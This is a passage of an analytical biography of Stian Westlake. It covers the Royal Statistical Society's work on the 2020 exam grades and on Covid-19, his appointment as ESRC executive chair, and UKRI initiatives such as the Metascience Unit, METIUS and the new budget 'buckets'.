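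The reviewers found that staff at all four exam regulators had acted with honesty and integrity in a very difficult task. They found "limited professional statistical consensus" on the method, and said that consulting a wider range of outside experts might have helped to build it. The regulators had not fully explained how uncertain the results were, and few people had checked individual grades before results day, so the strangest cases reached the press first. These findings support the RSS's case for openness, but the reviewers did not rule on the confidentiality agreement. They accepted that the regulators had reasons for not publishing the full method early, such as lack of time and concern that schools would change their grades if they knew how the model worked. The RSS had argued that it was too late for schools to do that by the time Ofqual described its model in public.

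Their main conclusion was that public confidence depends as much on openness and on what people will accept as on technical design. They also applied this to machine learning and artificial intelligence in the public sector. They also worried that officials would now avoid models altogether. In January 2021 the education secretary had promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" for that year's grades. But in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021), the Royal Statistical Society said that the limit on grade inflation had been too low in 2020 and that the new plans risked being too lax.

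Nason and Williamson might have helped Ofqual choose a better model, but that model would probably have failed too. Four different models failed in four countries, and Taylor told MPs that the basic mistake was believing the public would ever accept calculated grades.

### The Covid-19 Task Force

The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS CEO Stian Westlake to step down* (2023) credited him with having "led on the Society's work on Covid-19". *Witness Statement of Andrew Garrett, President of the Royal Statistical Society* (Garrett, 2025), given as evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, is the fullest account of who did what, and it describes a more limited role for Westlake. Sylvia Richardson, then president-elect, proposed the task force on 24 March 2020. She and Spiegelhalter co-chaired it from its launch in April, three months before Westlake started. A steering group of senior statisticians,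 which did not include him, produced and approved most of the work. But Garrett names him among the key decision-makers, and says that the co-chairs and the chief executive made most of the decisions about which topics to take up, which partners to work with, and what to say to government and the media.

The RSS had no formal way of advising ministers, so it published statements, wrote letters and gave evidence to MPs. This suited Westlake, a former ministerial adviser, but the government did not always take the society's advice. In July 2020 the task force proposed a way to learn more from the test-and-trace system, which told close contacts of infected people to stay at home for 14 days. Officials lacked good evidence on how many of these contacts had the virus, when they had caught it, or whether they stayed in. The task force suggested choosing households at random and visiting each one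 twice to offer tests and check who was at home, on a random day in the first five days of isolation and another in the remaining nine. The results could have shown whether 14 days was the right length of isolation. Sheila Bird, who chaired a joint panel of the RSS and the health department, wrote to the health secretary about the plan, but the government never adopted it.

The society's partnership with the Turing Institute had more practical effect. From August 2020, their joint Health Data Lab developed a way to correct local counts of positive Covid tests, which are misleading because the people who get tested are not typical of their area. Health officials received the corrected figures from March 2021.

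The RSS's working group on diagnostic tests also began before Westlake arrived, in June 2020. Its co-chairs, Ashby and Jon Deeks, signed off its work themselves. Its six members were worried that companies were selling new Covid-19 tests without good evidence of how well they worked. The Royal Statistical Society's *Diagnostic Tests Working Group Report* (June 2021) made 22 recommendations: ten on study design, six on regulation and six on transparency. The group wanted researchers to evaluate each test in the setting where people would use it, because a test that does well in a laboratory may do worse in a school hall. It asked the medicines regulator to revise its licensing process and to consider the harm from wrong results as well as the device's physical safety. It also recommended that researchers publish their study plans and results.

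The group also stressed that what a test result means depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. Two figures describe a test's accuracy: sensitivity, the percentage of infected people it detects, and specificity, the percentage of uninfected people it correctly clears.

In this invented example, 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. If 5 per cent of them are infected, the test detects 400 of the 500 cases and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 healthy people, so about four in five positive results are correct. If only 0.1 per cent are infected, it detects eight of the ten cases but wrongly flags about 100 healthy people, so only about 7 per cent of positive results are correct.

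In early 2021, the government planned to offer rapid tests to secondary pupils without symptoms. The Royal Statistical Society warned that false positives would keep healthy children out of school.

Thomas House, Elizabeth Fearon and Martyn Fyles, who work on statistics and epidemiology, called the report useful and well argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Royal Statistical Society report from their Diagnostic Tests Working*, but pointed out that only six people had written what looked like the view of the whole RSS. Their more serious objection was that many of the report's examples came from mass testing, which was meant to limit the spread of the virus, but the group did not discuss in detail how to measure whether testing achieved that. A test that misses some cases may still be worth using if the alternative is a lockdown. The group did discuss infectiousness separately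 from infection, and noted that there was no agreed standard for measuring it, but that does not fully answer the criticism. Garrett came closer in a later statement, which suggested assigning schools at random to different isolation policies and comparing infections and days of school missed.

### "A problem of organisation"

In *Empowering statistical leaders*, a 2021 essay for the OSR, Westlake described why statistical projects fail in badly run organisations. He argued that senior people leave statisticians out of planning and ask for data late, often to justify a decision they have already made. Managers who know little about statistics set unrealistic goals and leave no time to try things out. The project disappoints everyone, and good statisticians leave. People then talk of "mutant algorithms", Boris Johnson's name for the exam-grading model, but Westlake thought the underlying fault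 lay in how organisations treat their statisticians, not in the data or the methods.

Westlake wanted senior leaders to learn enough statistics to use it well, and statisticians to have the training and chance to become senior leaders. He also called for more mentoring, a more diverse profession and more ways into it, such as apprenticeships. He cited the national Covid-19 infection survey and the RECOVERY trial of treatments as examples of what statisticians can do when organisations use them properly.

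The exams affair fits part of this argument. Taylor told the Education Committee that Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them, and that calculated grades were only its third choice. The education secretary then announced them without consulting Ofqual further, which is the kind of commissioning Westlake describes. But Ofqual did have statistical advice, and tested 11 or 12 models before picking one. The RSS's own complaints were partly about method, such as the treatment of teachers' rankings as error-free, so both the organisation and the methodology were at fault. The essay also offers little evidence, and Westlake, as head of a professional body for statisticians, could be expected to say that they deserve better jobs. His claim is still worth checking in other cases, because a public body that blames the algorithm may commission the next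 one in the same way.

### Departure

Westlake resigned in February 2023, after his appointment to the ESRC, and stayed until 22 May. Emmerson again served as acting chief executive until Sarah Cumbers took over in September.

Besides the Covid-19 work, the RSS credited him with a substantial increase in membership and a range of new funding sources. Its announcement gave no figures for the funding. In June 2020 the society told MPs that it had around 10,000 members. Its *Report and financial statements* for 2022 put the total at more than 11,400, up roughly 14 per cent, and that total included a record 6,700 fellows. Richardson, by then president, attributed the record partly to a better scheme for employers to enrol their staff. Staff enrolled through the scheme made up more than 18 per cent of the fellows. The following year's report put total membership above 12,000, but it also covers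 the months after he left. Some of the growth may not have lasted, since Garrett gave the figure as "over 11,000" in March 2025.

The RSS also moved further into data science under Westlake. In 2022 the society and its partner bodies introduced professional standards for data scientists, and five RSS members were among the first 13 people to try out the new certificate. The society also began work on Real World Data Science, a website that had published more than 50 practical articles by the end of 2023.

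## Executive chair of the Economic and Social Research Council since 2023

On 22 February 2023 Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, named Westlake the next executive chair of the ESRC. The council had been without a permanent head for two years, during which Alison Park led it. According to Times Higher Education's *Ex-ministerial adviser heads Economic and Social Research Council* (2023), an independent panel had approved an earlier candidate, the economist Jonathan Michie, president of Kellogg College, Oxford, but Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, vetoed him. Press reports linked the veto to claims that Michie had once belonged to the Communist Party, and to a book he wrote in 1989 with Seumas Milne, who later ran communications for the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn.

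Kingman had complained about similar delays across the research councils when he left UKRI in 2021. He accused the government of "collective political policing" of candidates, which he said slowed appointments and often produced "strange, unexplained decisions".

The government opened a new competition in July 2022. According to the UK government's *Economic and Social Research Council, Executive Chair* (2023), four people assessed the candidates: a senior official from the business department, UKRI's chief executive Ottoline Leyser, the former science minister David Willetts, and Gerard Lyons as the independent member. Donelan then chose Westlake for a term of up to six years. He started in June 2023, according to his UKRI profile. He still held the post in November 2026 and could stay until 2029.

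A reader commenting on the Times Higher article called the appointment a disgrace, because a minister had picked "one of their own" when a panel of professors should have picked a professor. The demand for a professor misjudges the job, since the advertisement asked for experience in applying social science and for credibility with ministers and businesses as well as academics. The charge of favouritism is harder to dismiss, because the government had reportedly rejected one economist for his left-wing associations before it appointed a former adviser to three Conservative ministers. But that sequence doesn't prove that politics decided the appointment, and Westlake had also run a learned society. In UKRI's *New ESRC Executive Chair announced*, Leyser, who had sat on the selection panel and so was partly defending her own judgement, praised his record of putting social and data science "at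 the heart of decision making".

### What the executive chair decides

Ministers choose the executive chair and set UKRI's overall budget. The executive chair answers to UKRI's chief executive and board, and works with the ESRC's own council to set its strategy. The strategy includes how to balance projects that researchers propose against programmes on themes the ESRC has chosen, and how much to spend on postgraduate training and long-term facilities such as data services. When the post was advertised in 2022, the ESRC had an annual core budget of over £180 million, access to further funds that UKRI's councils share, and about 210 staff in Swindon and London. Executive chairs also sit on UKRI's executive committee and may lead work across the councils.

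Ministers are not supposed to interfere in scientific decisions. Salmon (2026), in *The future relationship between politics and research in the UK*, credits successive secretaries of state with refusing to overrule funding decisions, even when appearing to act would have helped their reputations. He also recalls a "disastrous" exception, when Donelan, the minister who appointed Westlake, tried to interfere with the work of an equality and diversity advisory group at Research England, another part of UKRI.

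At the end of 2023 Westlake visited the London School of Economics and set out his plans for 2024. LSE reported that he wanted ESRC research to have more impact and to fit better with the government's medium- and long-term spending priorities. He also promised less paperwork for applicants, support for the full range of research careers, and a commitment to academic freedom. In *One year of leading UKRI* (2026), UKRI's new chief executive, Ian Chapman, conceded that researchers still complained of long and complex applications, and that they were right to.

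In *Rigour, pluralism, impact* (2026), a post on his newsletter, Magic Smoke, Westlake explained what he thinks the money should achieve. He argued that a healthy social science needs all three qualities. Without rigour, it produces the kind of plausible books, built on weak research, that fill airport bookshops. Without a concern for impact, researchers write only for each other. Without pluralism, by which he means real differences in outlook among researchers, a field falls into groupthink, and bad work gets through because everyone likes its conclusion.

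Westlake expected people to object to the third requirement on the grounds that good researchers will follow the evidence whatever their politics. He replied that even very good researchers have to choose which questions to ask and which methods to learn, and that their outlook affects those choices. He also gave the practical reason that research depends on the consent of taxpayers, many of whom don't share social scientists' views. This is a reasonable case for pluralism, but it is hard for a funder to act on. A council can check applicants' methods, but it could hardly ask about their politics, especially after the Michie affair.

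### The Metascience Unit

Westlake told Coe that he had led UKRI's work on metascience. UKRI does this work mainly through the UK Metascience Unit, which it set up jointly with the science department in 2024. The unit's *A year in metascience* describes its purpose as applying the scientific method to the way science works. The unit has its own heads, including Ben Steyn, who writes about its investments and the reasons for them. Steyn and Westlake both spoke about its first year in June 2025, at the Metascience 2025 conference session *A year in the work of the UK Metascience Unit*. Westlake is probably a senior sponsor of the unit within UKRI, which would fit the cross-council role in his job description, so he shouldn't get personal credit for each experiment.

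The best known of these is a trial of distributed peer review. Normally a council has to find outside experts for each application, and many of them decline or reply late. In distributed review, the applicants review one another. If 60 teams apply and each reviews eight others, every application can receive eight reviews, all from people with a strong reason to meet the deadline. The unit tried this on one funding call, and Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that it saved a lot of administrative time. RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* says the method could halve the time researchers wait for a decision, though RoRI (the Research on Research Institute) isn't neutral, because it contributed to the evidence behind the method.

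The government now plans a large expansion of distributed review, from one call to all of UKRI's research councils. A faster decision isn't necessarily a better one. Reviewers competing for the same money have an incentive to mark each other down, and they may know less about a proposal than a specialist would. To find out whether the method picks better research, UKRI would have to follow the funded projects for years, ideally alongside others chosen in the usual way.

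According to a report published by the UK government, the unit has also given outside researchers large-scale access to UKRI's award data for the first time and has funded five groups of universities to study it. This partly addresses Westlake's 2025 complaint that UKRI had left decades of grant data largely unused.

The unit's main subject for 2026 to 2028 is how science should work in an age of AI. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) summarised a paper Steyn published in October 2026 on using AI to judge research. Steyn argued that peer review is slow, costly and subjective, and that citation counts are a poor measure of a paper's quality. He wants a "basket of indicators", each produced with AI and tested for one quality, such as novelty, rigour or impact. He opposes simply asking a language model to review a paper, because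 nobody would be clearly accountable for the verdict.

Testing these indicators will be difficult. The obvious things to compare a novelty score with are expert opinion and citations, both of which Steyn finds wanting. An indicator that agreed with them would share their faults, and one that disagreed might be wrong. The unit is also paying for philosophers of science to consider who should decide how much each indicator counts, a question much like those the RSS had put to Ofqual about exam grades. Steyn stressed that the unit's job is to build evidence and that UKRI has not committed to using the results. But Chapman wrote a few days earlier that UKRI was considering how AI might make assessment more efficient, so it may face pressure to adopt something before the evidence is ready.

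### Smart data and METIUS

Westlake is also interim senior responsible officer of Smart Data Research UK, a programme that gives researchers secure access to data people create by using digital services, such as shopping or travel records. In British government, a senior responsible officer is accountable for whether a programme meets its aims. According to the programme's profile, he is also a trustee of two charities, the Mohn Westlake Foundation and the Two Magpies Fund, and holds fellowships of the Academy of Social Sciences and, on an honorary basis, the Market Research Society.

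The ESRC's largest investment in AI as a tool for policymakers is METIUS, short for Mobilising Evidence Through AI and User-informed Synthesis. The council announced the plan at a United Nations summit in September 2024. It named the winning team a year later, as Newcastle University's *AI investment to guide global policy with scientific evidence* (2025) shows. Queen's University Belfast leads the project, which began on 1 October 2025 and will run for five years. The £11.5 million usually quoted for the project is its full cost. The ESRC limited its contribution to £9.2 million in the call for applications, UKRI's *Transforming global evidence*.

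If ministers want to know whether tutoring helps poorer pupils to catch up, a team of researchers currently has to search for every relevant study, discard the unsuitable ones, extract the results, judge how reliable each study is and write a review. This is slow, and the review starts to go out of date as soon as it appears. METIUS is meant to use AI tools to speed up the searching, sorting and extraction, while experts supply the judgement. The team would then update the review as new studies came out, making it what people in the field call a "living" review. METIUS will also map which questions researchers have studied heavily and which they have neglected. The first subjects are education, crime and justice, climate and the environment, and international development.

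UKRI acknowledged in the call that AI brings problems of bias and data extraction errors. It asked the team to consider connecting its tools to the software civil servants already use to prepare briefings, so that officials would not need to search for the evidence. To justify the project, UKRI cited an analysis, commissioned by the ESRC and the Government Office for Science, in which research it had already funded addressed 81 per cent of the priority evidence gaps that departments had identified.

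Nesta and the ESRC had started the Alliance for Useful Evidence in 2012 for much the same reason. METIUS can make evidence faster and easier to find, but officials also ignore research because it arrives after the decision or points to something unpopular, and better software won't change that. Westlake also warned in his October 2026 post, though not in reference to METIUS, that policymakers and the public often prefer "settled science" to ambiguity. A short AI summary could easily make them more certain than the studies justify.

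METIUS has published little so far. *Mobilising evidence through artificial intelligence* (Garside, 2026) described the methods strand that Exeter and Newcastle universities run, and listed the project as ongoing, without any finished reviews or tools. This is not yet a sign of failure, because the timetable allowed nine months for planning and then a formal review of the longer-term plans, which would have fallen in July 2026. The project is also part of a wider international effort to which funders, including the Wellcome Trust, have committed $126 million.

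### The buckets

While METIUS was getting started, UKRI was changing how it divides its whole budget, which it now sorts into four "buckets" by purpose. The first funds curiosity-driven research, in which researchers choose the questions. The second funds work on national priorities such as the industrial strategy, and the third helps innovative companies grow. The fourth pays for things the others rely on, such as infrastructure and skills.

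Chapman justified the change by arguing that UKRI, which had just received a record four-year budget, owed the public a clearer account of what its money achieves. Westlake also sees a benefit for researchers. He told Coe that Patrick Vallance, as science minister, had repeatedly defended curiosity-driven research, and that it was "really good" to have it set down as a separate element. Money in a visible budget line is harder to divert to the latest political priority.

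The reform has also hurt some people. Chapman accepted that parts of the sector were seeing "negative implications", which he called short-term adjustments for the sake of a better system. Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) said that UKRI had "ripped up whole budget lines" and faced a backlash over issues ranging from research culture to radio telescopes.

Social science is hard to divide between the buckets. Westlake wrote in October 2026 that it is inherently applied, because even its most curiosity-driven work usually starts from how people behave and often affects how they live. An economist who studies why small firms are slow to buy software may be following her own curiosity, but her findings are also useful to the industrial strategy. Under the old system the ESRC could fund her without deciding which bucket her work belonged in. If funding now depends on that decision,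 social scientists could compete in both buckets or lose out in both, with the first favouring basic science and the second favouring technology. Much will depend on how Westlake and his colleagues apply the categories.

### Can research funding deliver growth?

Three of the buckets match the three ways Westlake told Coe UKRI helps the economy. The first is curiosity-driven research, which supplies the ideas behind later growth. The second is applied research with businesses, which brings in private investment and produces results sooner. Here UKRI can also create a market, for example with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before anyone has made it. Westlake said UKRI was using these commitments for quantum computing. The third is helping businesses "start, scale and stay in the UK", which is mainly Innovate UK's job.

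He wanted UKRI to be more selective about which companies it backs. He used an example from Tom Adeyoola, Innovate UK's executive chair. Innovate UK employs skilled people to choose between applicants, but it had been funding them at the same rate as the R&D tax credit scheme, which pays any company that meets the rules. A new programme, Velocity, is meant to use more judgement. This approach revives the advice of *The Vital 6%*, and it is still hard to pick the right firms in advance. If Innovate UK's staff approved applicants at the same rate as an automatic scheme, they were not being very selective, but that doesn't show they would choose well if they were.

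Westlake said UKRI "is not going to deliver economic growth on its own", though he called it vital. He said planning and finance for growing companies, both themes of his work since *Plan I*, also had to improve.

Two days before the interview appeared, *UKRI's theory of growth is not what we think* (Coe, 2026) listed the economic aims in UKRI's new strategy, including better jobs, new markets, higher living standards, less regional inequality and more investment. Coe thought it "almost certainly true" that UKRI tries to do too much and spreads its money too thinly, but he blamed this partly on a decade of governments that kept giving it new tasks. Westlake answered that these aims are benefits of successful research, and that UKRI itself does fewer things.

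That is a fair point about the list, but some of the benefits compete. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "growth in every postcode". Haskel and Westlake argued in *Restarting the Future* that the intangible economy does best in crowded cities, where ideas spread easily. Funding the places with the strongest research may therefore raise national output but widen the gap between regions, while spreading the money evenly may narrow the gap but reduce output. UKRI will sometimes have to choose between these aims.

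Two economists, Webber and Collins (2026), make a more radical objection in *Science and university research can’t deliver economic growth*. They point out that GDP measures the financial value of what a country sells, minus the cost of the materials and services used to produce it. A more efficient factory therefore adds to growth only if customers buy more or pay more, and scientists have little influence over either.

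The argument is a useful reminder that an invention without customers adds nothing to GDP, but it goes too far. Statisticians adjust growth figures for inflation, so a general rise in prices doesn't count as growth, and they try to allow for improvements in quality. A new drug or a cheaper way to make steel can raise measured output, though the adjustments are imperfect. Westlake could also accept much of what Webber and Collins say about selling, since he and Haskel count brands and marketing as intangible investment. Like Westlake, Webber and Collins want the government to finance the use of research by industry, and they praise its support for Croda, a Yorkshire chemicals company, in expanding production for Covid-19 vaccines.

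### AI in the economy and society

In the same November 2026 interview, Westlake named Google DeepMind, the AI company founded in London, as a British success that had made a "material" difference to the economy, though it had not transformed it.

He had been more enthusiastic about AI as a research tool when UKRI announced METIUS in September 2025. In UKRI's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*, he said AI had "enormous potential" to turn scattered research into useful summaries, which could help officials deliver better results for citizens. In a passing remark in his October 2026 post, he wondered whether "super-intelligent AI", or researchers who used it, might one day take in every necessary perspective, so that a field would no longer need people with different outlooks. He thought this was false in practice for human researchers. None of these three statements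 addresses AI risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The ESRC addresses some of the risks of AI in the research it funds. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence in the economy and society*, last updated in May 2026, lists job losses, biased decisions, fake news, and threats to democracy and national security among the possible harms of AI. These are the council's words and may not be Westlake's own. The council's investments include the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre, which studies how AI and other technologies change jobs, and the Productivity Institute, which studies how firms adopt them and how that affects output. The two centres could test Westlake's 2014 argument that Britain's problem was too few robots.
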